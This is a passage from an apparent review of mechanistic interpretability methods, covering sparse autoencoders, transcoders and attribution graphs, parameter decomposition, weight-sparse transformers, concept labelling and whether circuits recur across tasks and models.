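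The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. Some other suggestions probably reflect the word from which the researchers started the embedding. For a word that meant "use the word 'like' a lot", the model's synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "single", and the researchers had started that embedding from "single". These synonyms had almost no effect on the model's use of "like".

In all these experiments, someone has to choose the examples, and the model's internal computation remains unexplained. The methods in the rest of this section start from the network's internals.

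### Learning a dictionary of directions

Principal component analysis, an older way of finding the main directions in data, can't separate features in superposition, because it never returns more directions than there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder can. It has two layers, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of strengths f, one for each latent:

f = ReLU(Wh + b).

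W and b are learned numbers, and ReLU sets anything negative to zero. The decoder is a matrix D whose columns are the dictionary's directions. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results, which gives the reconstruction Df. Training adjusts W, b and D over a large number of activations to reduce

‖h − Df‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the total strength of the latents, which favours using few of them. The directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making every strength smaller and every direction longer. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents.

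Suppose a network represents three features in two dimensions, with French text in the direction (1, 0), computer code in the direction (−0.5, 0.87) and poetry in the direction (−0.5, −0.87). Most inputs contain only one of the three. The researcher knows none of this and sees only the activations, which are pairs of numbers. Suppose also that training gives the SAE three latents with these directions, and that its encoder measures how far an activation extends along each. For code at strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.73). The encoder's readings are −1, 2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 0, 2 and 0. The decoder then multiplies the code direction by 2 and recovers the activation exactly.

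The error term alone wouldn't have led to this dictionary, because four latents that point right, left, up and down can also rebuild every activation perfectly. But to rebuild code at strength 1, they need 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", a total of 1.37, while the code latent needs only 1. The penalty therefore favours the three directions that the network uses.

In the same example, the SAE misreads the strength of features in two cases. The first is when two features are active together. French poetry, with both features at strength 1, gives (0.5, −0.87). The readings are 0.5 for French, −1 for code and 0.5 for poetry, so the SAE identifies the right features but reads each at half its strength. The second case occurs even with one feature, because of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the loss for plain French text is lowest when the French latent reads 0.95, although the true strength is 1.

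Real SAEs have errors too, and researchers measure how much they matter by replacing the network's original activation with the reconstruction. Sharkey and colleagues report that with a 16-million-latent SAE inserted at one layer, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. They also report that in GPT-2 small, reconstructions reduced performance by 10% when the SAEs were trained on data from the task in question, and by 40% when they were trained on general text. A larger dictionary reduces the error but takes more computation, and a dictionary large enough to have one latent for every input would explain nothing.

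Some researchers add the missing part of the activation back as an "error node". This restores the network's output, but the node contains everything the SAE failed to explain. Researchers can predict much of this error from the original activation with a linear formula, so SAEs seem to be missing something systematic, not just noise.

The method would be easier to trust if we had reason to think the directions exist before anyone looks for them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) offers a mathematical argument for this. Suppose that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M, that the features occur in enough combinations, and that the directions are distinct enough for the features to be recovered from the sum. Then no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K directions per input,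 and any dictionary with fewer than M directions in total must use at least 2K of them for some input.

They compare this to inventing a vocabulary, in which separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better than a single word for the pair. Somebody who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might save effort with the single word, but she would need a second word for "without the pavement" to describe a tree on its own.

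The theorem can't show that real networks meet its conditions. But Peng and colleagues use a second theorem to predict that small SAEs should find the most common features and that larger ones should keep these while adding rarer ones. They trained SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger size. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, while principal component analysis usually gave no overlap and never more than 15%. These results are good evidence for a common core of features in these two models. But about 30% of the features in the smaller SAEs didn't persist, and embedding models may be tidier than models that write text.

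The SAE constructs the directions, but a person still has to choose the layer, the training text, the number of latents and the value of λ, and then work out what each latent means. The choice of text can determine whether a useful latent exists. Researchers generally found no good latent for the concept of refusing a harmful request in SAEs trained on general text, but they did find one in SAEs trained on chat conversations.

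### Replacing part of the model

An SAE describes the activation at one place in the network, but not how the network gets from one activation to the next. A transcoder tries to describe that step by imitating an MLP block. Its encoder reads the block's input, and its decoder predicts what the block will add. Each latent therefore stands for a simple rule that adds a particular direction to the output when a particular direction is present in the input.

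Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the description when a network carries the same feature through several layers. If aᵏ is the list of latent strengths at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer l is

ŷˡ = D¹⁻ˡa¹ + D²⁻ˡa² + … + Dˡ⁻ˡaˡ,

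where Dᵏ⁻ˡ is the decoder from layer k to layer l. Training reduces the squared difference from the real MLP outputs, added up over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, trained transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models at the time.

Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder produced a "replacement model". The largest replacement model for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of a set of test prompts. The set included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so this figure leaves out the easiest cases. Even so, a model that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts is a poor guide to how the original works.

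For a particular prompt, the researchers therefore added back the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs at every layer and position, and fixed the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected model has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Its remaining calculations are nearly all linear, so the researchers can calculate how much each earlier latent contributed to a later one's activity.

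In an attribution graph, the nodes are the active latents, the prompt tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. The value of an edge from a latent is the latent's strength multiplied by the weight that connects it to the target. For example, suppose a latent has strength 2 and a connection of 0.3, so it contributes 0.6. If two other latents contribute 0.5 and −0.2, the target's total input is 0.9. If that total exceeds the target's threshold, the target becomes active and can contribute to later nodes.

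Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers remove the nodes and edges that least influence the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which together explain 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, and the researchers then group similar latents, label the groups and look for the main paths.

One of their graphs shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised its acronym. Three paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs from latents that represent the word to latents that favour its first letter at the right place in the acronym. The paths meet at a group of latents labelled "say DAG", which raises the score of "DAG". The word latents also have direct edges to the output. Two more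 groups of latents contribute, one active inside acronyms and the other active after an N at the start of an acronym.

"National" has almost no influence in this graph, although the model must somehow take account of the N already in the text. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects which positions the attention heads attend to. Because they fixed the attention weights, the graph can show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. A follow-up, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), explained attention weights through pairs of interacting features and added them to the graphs. OpenAI researchers have since called this progress, but say that superposition across heads usually keeps the result from being a simple circuit.

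The two corrections also don't show whether the original model works the way the graph suggests. To check, Ameisen and colleagues changed the activation along a latent's direction in the original model and looked for the effects the graph predicted. They report that most results broadly matched the predictions, with some deviations. The method constructs both units and connections, but people choose the prompt, decide how much to remove, group and name the latents, and design the checks.

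### Splitting the weights

A transcoder imitates an MLP block with a different kind of calculation, so even a perfect imitation wouldn't identify which of the network's own weights produced the block's output. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and others published a first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. Later that year they published stochastic parameter decomposition, which needs less compute. The latest version is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues presented in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). Most of the core team work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

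VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices plus a small remainder:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each term, or subcomponent, reads one direction V from the incoming activation and writes one direction U. Suppose V is (1, 0) and U is (0, 2). For the activation (3, 5), the subcomponent reads 3 and writes (0, 6). For (0, 5), it reads 0 and writes nothing, so deleting it on that input would make no difference. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

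Any matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind. VPD looks for one in which each input needs as few subcomponents as possible. A second network learns to predict how important each subcomponent is for each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential). If the prediction is 0, multiplying the subcomponent by any number between 0 and 1 should not change the model's output. If the prediction is 1, the subcomponent has to stay as it is.

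This must hold for every combination of unneeded subcomponents. Suppose one subcomponent raises a score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, but deleting either one alone changes it, so VPD should count both as important. There are too many combinations to test them all, so training uses random ones and adversarial ones, which an optimiser picks to change the output as much as possible. The complete loss has five terms: two measure how much the random and adversarial deletions change the output, two penalise subcomponents for being important on many inputs, and one keeps the remainder Δ small.

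Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents for its 24 attention and MLP matrices, and about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, a token needs 205 of them. To see how much of the model these subcomponents capture, they left out the remainder and measured how well the model still predicted text.

| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Share of original training compute needed to match it |
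|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with unneeded ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how much ability a small increase in loss represents. Keeping only the subcomponents that VPD marks as important leaves a model about as good as the original was after roughly a tenth of its training. That is similar to the GPT-4 result, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out that they decomposed a whole model while the SAE replaced one layer. But their model is tiny, and they warn that the measure is hard to compare between models whose training may have differed in compute efficiency.

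Adversarial deletions do more damage. After 20 steps of optimisation, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original's is 0.83, and the model's text still makes some sense. After 160 steps, the divergence is 25.3. So the model still needs some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents, although the researchers don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack.

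When all four MLP blocks were replaced, VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders for the same number of active units. But VPD had been trained on the model's final output, and the transcoders on the output of each layer. When every method trained on the same objective, VPD was no longer consistently better, though it performed better when the test conditions differed from those in training.

VPD's clearest advantage may be in the attention layers, where SAEs and transcoders have struggled. It finds subcomponents that span several heads. One is active on certain forms of verbs like "to be". Together with another subcomponent, it detects the word "it" followed by such a verb, which helps identify phrases like "it is raining". The researchers also edited the weights by hand to rewrite part of the model's method for predicting emotions.

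VPD still needs a person to set the number of subcomponents and the balance between the five loss terms, and to work out what the subcomponents do. It also doesn't always separate them properly. Some seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the activation pointed along V or against it. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that calling the results a network's true mechanisms assumes that networks outside toy examples have such mechanisms.

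### Training a network that is easier to describe

All the methods so far try to untangle an ordinary network after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent the tangling during training. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually increased the proportion of zeros until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

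The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each with a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the circuit, the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node fixed at its average value. A node is a neuron or one channel into or out of a block, and an edge is a single non-zero weight. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on its task.

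The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which mark comes next. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, and this task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that people could eventually find such circuits without choosing a task first.

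A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head computes the average number of opening brackets per token so far, and another checks whether that average is high enough for a nested list. The researchers realised that this circuit should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than a single bracket among 10. The complete model did fail in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting an unexpected failure from a circuit and then finding it is a better test than showing that the circuit reproduces familiar behaviour.

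They examined only three circuits this closely, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Finding the bracket circuit without a task in mind would probably be hard, because its components have well over 1,000 other connections. More complicated tasks still involve nodes with several meanings. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and presents evidence that a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

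The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, for both training and use. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match leading systems, and haven't managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. An explanation of a sparse model also may not apply to the models people use.

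Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. In the sparse model, they changed the channel that records the type of quotation mark from double to single, then translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary. They also suggest that if ordinary and sparse transformers learn the same motifs, researchers could work out the motifs in sparse models, where they are easy to see, and then look for them in large models that are too expensive to make sparse.

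## The case that the two differ only in degree

A motif that researchers work out in a sparse model becomes a template as soon as they look for it in a larger one. The description is the same in both studies, and the only difference is whether researchers had it before they examined the network. This suggests that templates and constructed descriptions are two ends of a scale. On this view, every method fixes something before anyone examines the network, and researchers who use the method well later revise part of what they fixed.

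Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, come close to this position. They argue that the choice of unit, whether a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a pattern across many neurons, is itself a hypothesis that researchers should revisit once they have results. In one of their examples, from neuroscience, researchers could still read the details of a task from prefrontal cortex activity after leaving out every neuron that individually responded to those details. Researchers who studied only single neurons would have missed this. They argue from past cases and report no new experiments, so the view depends on how the methods behave in practice.

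### What an encoder assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) already contains an assumption about how concepts are arranged, even though SAEs look like the clearest case of construction.

The encoder's last step turns its list of raw readings, v, into the latents' strengths. Hindupur and colleagues describe this step as a projection, which replaces v with the nearest list in some permitted set S:

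strengths = the list π in S that makes ‖π − v‖² smallest.

The type of SAE determines S. For a ReLU SAE, S contains every list without negative numbers. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest latents, so its S contains every list with no negative numbers and at most k positive ones. If v is (2, −1, 0.5), the nearest permitted list is (2, 0, 0.5) for ReLU, and (2, 0, 0) for TopK with k = 1. JumpReLU, another common type, sets every reading below a learned threshold to zero.

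This step limits the activations on which a latent can be active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can respond to only one concept if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK latent is active only when its value is among the k largest, which divides the space into wedges according to direction. TopK also allows the same number of active latents for every input, however many dimensions a concept needs.

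Some concepts don't fit these assumptions. The days of the week, for example, form a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts seem to need only one. Networks may also distinguish concepts by a vector's length, not just its direction.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the consequences on clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. A straight line could separate an outer cluster, far from the origin, from all the others, but could not do this for an inner cluster. They gave each latent an F1 score, which is 1 if the latent is active on every point in the cluster and on no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster and at most 0.5 on an inner one. TopK latents did fairly poorly on both.

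In another test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK could explain 80% of a cluster's variation only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small value of k worked for all five. The other SAEs used more latents for clusters that varied along more dimensions.

The researchers then designed an SAE, SpaDE, for concepts with these properties. It stores reference points instead of directions and gives the most strength to the latents whose points are nearest to the activation. The latents' strengths are non-negative and add up to 1, so latents compete but the number of active ones can vary. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster, and on parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. In DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE had the most selective latents for all ten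 object classes, with perfect scores for a few, including French horns.

SpaDE also makes an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues don't claim SpaDE is the best choice for every network. All their tests used concepts that exclude one another, such as noun and verb. A language model's activation usually contains many features at once, so SpaDE's advantage may be smaller there. Still, the tests show that researchers can train two SAEs on the same activations and get different concepts because of a decision they made before training.

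### Concepts on curves

Nearly all SAEs are also built on the assumption that a concept is a direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a concept lies on a curve or a curved surface instead. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, sets of texts that differed mainly in one respect, such as a person's age, a temperature, a colour or a day of the week. Similar values produced nearby activations, which formed smooth curved shapes. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's answers also changed gradually, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

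An SAE could describe the circle of weekdays in two ways. It could use three latents whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in the plane of the circle, and combine them at different strengths to rebuild every point on the circle, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. Together these latents describe the whole week, but no single one is easy to name. The SAE could also use seven latents, each active only near its own day, which they call tiling. Each of these has an obvious name, but no single latent shows that Thursday follows Wednesday.

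The researchers trained five types of SAE on Llama's activations for 500 million tokens of text. The SAEs mostly fell in between, spreading each shape over many partly redundant latents, which the paper calls dilution. Rebuilding a shape took far more latents than the shape has dimensions. For calendar years, some latents became active once every ten years, depending on the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Someone interpreting these latents one at a time might conclude that the model has a separate concept for years ending in 7.

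Bhalla and colleagues then tried to work out which latents belong together. They recorded only whether each latent was on or off and fitted an Ising model, a statistical model from physics. It gives each latent a general tendency to be on and each pair a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. Negative couplings matter because latents for Monday and Thursday belong to the same circle even if they are almost never active together.

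Groups of strongly coupled latents corresponded to temperature, colour and political bias. Another group, which nobody had been looking for, represented how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Comparing the latents' directions, the method earlier researchers had used, failed to separate the groups.

The method found a new concept, but the researchers needed known concepts to validate the method. They compared five measures of whether latents belong together by checking which gave the right groups for colours, days and temperature. They also describe regrouping as a workaround, because it becomes unreliable when a latent belongs to several concepts.

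### Old words for new units

An SAE can have millions of latents, so researchers usually have a language model label them. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of these methods, traces the approach to a 2023 project in which OpenAI researchers labelled every neuron in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they collected the text fragments that activated it most strongly, showed these to GPT-4 and asked for a short description. In an illustration from the survey, fragments about childhood memories, the power of science and a rewarding career lead to the label "personal experiences or opinions".

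To score a label, the researchers gave it to a second language model, called the simulator, along with some text. The simulator guessed the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or higher.

Later researchers have tried easier and harder tests. Some have the simulator predict only whether a text would activate the unit at all. Others check that the unit is more active on texts that fit the label than on texts that don't. In the strictest test, researchers activate the unit artificially and see whether the output changes as the label predicts. Feldhus and Kopf recommend more of these interventions, since most scores still measure only correlation.

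Labels lose information. They are usually based on a unit's strongest activations, although the unit may respond to something else at lower strengths, and they are often too general. They also change with the wording of the request and the choice of labelling model. Even a high score may partly reflect the simulator's ability to guess activations from the text.

Some methods from 2025 address part of this. One considers a unit's effect on the output as well as the texts that activate it, and another allows several labels for a unit with unrelated meanings. A third infers what an attention head does from its weights by checking the head against relations that people listed in advance, such as country to capital, so it is a template method.

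Other researchers do not use units. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. This method requires no dictionary, but someone has to choose the training examples and questions. A plausible answer may also come from the answering model's general knowledge rather than the activation.

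A language model can write any label, so automatic labelling is much less restricted than a probing study with a fixed list. But its labels still consist of existing words, and Hewitt and colleagues warned that these can misdescribe a network's concepts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to measure the mismatch. It defines a concept as a set of inputs and compares that set with the set of inputs on which a latent is active.

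Suppose a latent is active on all 100 tigers in a collection of pictures and on 300 cars. A researcher who starts with the concept "tiger" finds a latent that is active on every tiger, but if she starts with the latent, she finds that three quarters of its inputs are cars. If its strongest activations are on tigers, an automatic label will probably still be "tiger". Zhang and colleagues show that searching for a unit to match a concept and searching for a concept to match a unit need not give the same pairs. They also point out that such a latent mixes two concepts only relative to human vocabulary. By their definition, its inputs form a single concept that people have no word for.

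This argument applies to names more than to units. A researcher can delete a latent and measure the effect without naming it, but she needs words to explain the result to someone else or to predict what the latent will do on a new kind of text.

### Templates that researchers had to change

Studies that begin with a template don't always end with the same one. One example is Othello-GPT, the Othello network mentioned earlier. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it on lists of moves without showing it a board. Only non-linear probes could read well whether each square was empty, black or white, so the network seemed to store the board in a complicated form.

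In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) still described the board square by square, but labelled each piece "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player about to move, instead of by colour. They trained linear probes to read these labels, and the probes worked very well. When they pushed an activation along one of the probes' directions, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

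We can explain with arithmetic why linear probes for black and white failed. Let m be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't. Let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The piece is black when m and t are equal, so m × t = 1. If we plot the four combinations as the corners of a square, the two black cases are at opposite corners and so are the two white ones, which means no straight line can separate black from white. A linear probe therefore can't recover the colour, even if a network stores m and t each along its own direction. A non-linear probe can multiply m and t, which is probably how the earlier non-linear probes succeeded.

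The experiments forced the researchers to revise the template, but only slightly. "Mine" and "theirs" are ordinary human concepts, and a person had to think of trying them.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), a study of line breaks by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, took the revision further. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width, and Claude 3.5 Haiku can predict where each line will end. In one prompt the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. This isn't trivial for a language model, because tokens don't come with a character count.

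Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and activation patching but made little progress. They later realized this was because they hadn't distinguished the number of characters so far from the width of the line, hadn't expected the model to store the width only at the line breaks, and had looked for each quantity along a single direction.

They then built an attribution graph, which contained latents for the position in the current line, the width of the previous line, the distance from the limit and the planned next word. The researchers couldn't identify these roles from the texts that activated the latents. Dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to line breaks, with no obvious difference between them. The roles became clear only when the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at known widths, from 15 to 150 characters, and measured how each latent's activity varied with the character count.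 *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, compares position latents with their automatic labels to show how the labels go wrong.

Ten latents together covered the character count, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55. The average activations for the 150 possible counts formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variation. Gurnee and colleagues could change whether the model started a new line by replacing the average for 42 characters with the average for another count.

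They also worked out how the model detects the end of a line. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the character count so that each count matches a slightly larger line width. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head's output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17, so it takes several heads with different offsets to cover the whole range.

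Some of the heads involved in counting also attend to "@@", a marker in code diffs. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the prompt about aluminum without changing the length of the line, the model became much less likely to predict the line break. Most of the 180 pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect.

Anyone could have proposed the character count as a concept at the outset. But the researchers needed the unlabelled latents to learn which quantities to separate and where to look for them, and the character count to understand what the latents were doing. Classifying the study as only template or only construction would leave out half of the work.

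### Assembling a mechanism from known parts

Even a mechanism that nobody has seen before may consist largely of familiar parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, suggest that interpretability researchers could learn from philosophers who have studied how scientists discover mechanisms. One of these, the philosopher of biology Lindley Darden, describes three strategies in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms* (2002).

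A researcher can start with an outline, which Darden calls a schema, and fill in the blanks. In 1952 James Watson sketched protein production as a path from DNA through RNA to protein, without knowing what happened at the RNA stage. Others later found three kinds of RNA with different roles. A single schema can also apply to two fields. "Produce variants, test them, and let some benefit" describes natural selection and, with different details, how the immune system selects cells that make useful antibodies.

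A researcher can also assemble a hypothesis from known modules. In 1970 biologists discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA back into DNA. This explained how some viruses insert their genes into a host's DNA. In 1988 other biologists used the same module to explain why bacteria seemed to produce useful mutations when they needed them, but the proposal was wrong.

The last strategy, chaining, is to reason from one stage of a mechanism to the next or the previous one. Biochemists worked backwards from the finished protein, while molecular biologists worked forwards from DNA, and they met at RNA.

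The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small fits all three strategies, with a simple algorithm as the schema, induction heads as a known module and path patching as a way to reason backwards from the output. Gurnee and colleagues also explained the counting by working backwards from the combined output of the attention heads to the token embeddings. The researchers had no template for either result, but they had seen many of the pieces before.

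Darden's examples also include discoveries that scientists did not predict from known parts. The biochemists' usual schema for making large molecules had places for ingredients, energy and enzymes but none for RNA, and reasoning backwards didn't lead them to it either. They were surprised to find it in their experiments, much as Wang and colleagues were surprised by the backup name movers. Darden presents the strategies as advice based on hindsight and doesn't claim that the scientists consciously followed them. Her account therefore supports the view that new mechanisms can come from old parts, but not that they always do.

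### Why the starting point still matters

Even if every method combines the two approaches, a researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed, and that choice determines which mistakes she can make and how likely she is to notice them.

In the study of line breaks, a linear probe predicted the character count from Claude's activations with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it accounted for 98.5% of the variation. A researcher who assumed that the count lies along one direction could easily have stopped there. She would have been wrong about the shape and unable to explain the heads that detect the end of a line, because their method depends on rotating a curve. A researcher who assumed a dictionary of directions would have reported ten separate latents, which Gurnee and colleagues accept as a true but needlessly complicated description. She would have treated one quantity as ten and could correct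 this by grouping the latents, whereas the first researcher would need to look for more dimensions.

The methods also behave differently when an assumption is false. A wrong algorithm should fail interchange interventions, but an SAE returns a complete dictionary whether or not the concepts suit its encoder. The SAE may even reconstruct the activations well, but Bhalla and colleagues found that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents describe a curve coherently. Hindupur and colleagues could see what the SAEs missed in their clusters only because they had made the clusters themselves.

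It is hard to treat the unit as a hypothesis with only one method, because testing an assumption requires a second method that doesn't share it. Gurnee and colleagues described the character count as latents, as a six-dimensional subspace, as a curve and as a set of 150 probes. The latents helped them get oriented, the subspace was best for interventions, and the curve made the comparison with the line width easier to understand.

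As methods, the two approaches therefore differ only in degree, but the difference can be large. Fixing a complete algorithm rules out far more than fixing the number of latents. The table compares the main methods so far and gives one mistake that each makes possible.

| Method | What researchers fix | What they derive from the network | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A concept and labelled examples | A direction | Finding information that the network never uses |
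| Test for a known motif | The pattern and the roles in it | The heads that fit the pattern | Assuming that the heads do their usual job |
| Circuit discovery by path patching | A task, comparison inputs and heads as units | The heads that matter and their roles | Missing heads that only act as backups |
| Distributed alignment search | An algorithm, a layer and a position | A rotation that locates each variable | Overlooking an algorithm that nobody proposed |
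| Sparse autoencoder | A layer, training text, number of latents and type of encoder | A dictionary of directions | Breaking one curved concept into many pieces |
| Grouping latents by joint activity | A dictionary, and on-or-off activity | Groups of related latents | Placing a latent with several meanings in the wrong group |
| Transcoder with attribution graph | A prompt, sparse latents and the original attention weights | Latents and the connections between them | Missing why information moved between words |
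| Adversarial parameter decomposition | Simple matrices as units, and the balance of the loss | Subcomponents of the weights | Treating two unrelated functions as one |
| Weight-sparse training | The share of non-zero weights, and a set of tasks | A small circuit for each task | Assuming that ordinary models have the same circuit |
| Automatic labelling | Existing vocabulary and a choice of example texts | The label that best fits the examples | Giving a unit a name that is too general |

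## Do known circuits recur across tasks and models?

Fixing a description in advance saves work only if the same mechanism recurs. The Circuits articles speculate that mechanisms do recur, across both models and tasks. If so, a researcher could work out a circuit in a small model and use it as a template for many larger ones. Otherwise, every new task needs its own investigation, and the researcher might as well build the description from the network each time.

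Early tests supported the claim. In 2024 Jack Merullo and colleagues compared the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium with the circuit for questions about coloured objects. The two shared 78% of their attention heads, according to Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Other researchers found that related sequence-continuation tasks share part of a circuit, and that circuits for similar edits to a string of characters overlap.

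The results across models were more mixed. Merullo's group found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit to identify indirect objects. Also in 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues concluded from Pythia, a family of openly available models, that circuits are consistent across training and scale, although larger models use more components. But Sun and Toneva reported that the circuit all the Pythia models share differs from the one in GPT-2.

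### Whole components and single neurons

Two tasks can share a head without sharing an algorithm, because the model may need that head for everything it does. Li and Subramani designed their study to distinguish shared algorithms from heads that every task needs. They used six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task.

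Patching every component separately on that many prompts would take too long, so they used EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), an approximation that scores all the components together. It runs the model on a prompt and on an altered copy with a different answer. It then multiplies each component's change in activation between the two runs by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that activation. The gradient is averaged over several steps between the two inputs.

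Li and Subramani defined a prompt's circuit as the 10% of components with the highest scores, and a task's circuit as every component that appeared in the circuits of at least half the task's prompts. They calculated reuse, the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Median reuse was 88.6% when the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were single MLP neurons.

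The 3.9% figure for neurons is low but well above chance. In a model with 300,000 neurons, a prompt's circuit has 30,000, and 3.9% of those is about 1,200. If each circuit were a random 10% of the model's neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half the circuits. On four of the six tasks, removing the recurring neurons also did much more damage than removing the same number of other neurons.

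Whole components also recur across unrelated tasks, so their high figure is less impressive than it looks. Removing a task's own component-level circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For neuron-level circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. In one Llama model, all six task circuits shared the same 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three heads). One of those heads mostly attended to the token marking the start of the text.

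This doesn't refute Merullo's result, since his 78% figure counts only attention heads and most of the overlap here came from MLP blocks. But addition and science questions presumably use different algorithms, so overlap between two circuits is poor evidence that their tasks share one.

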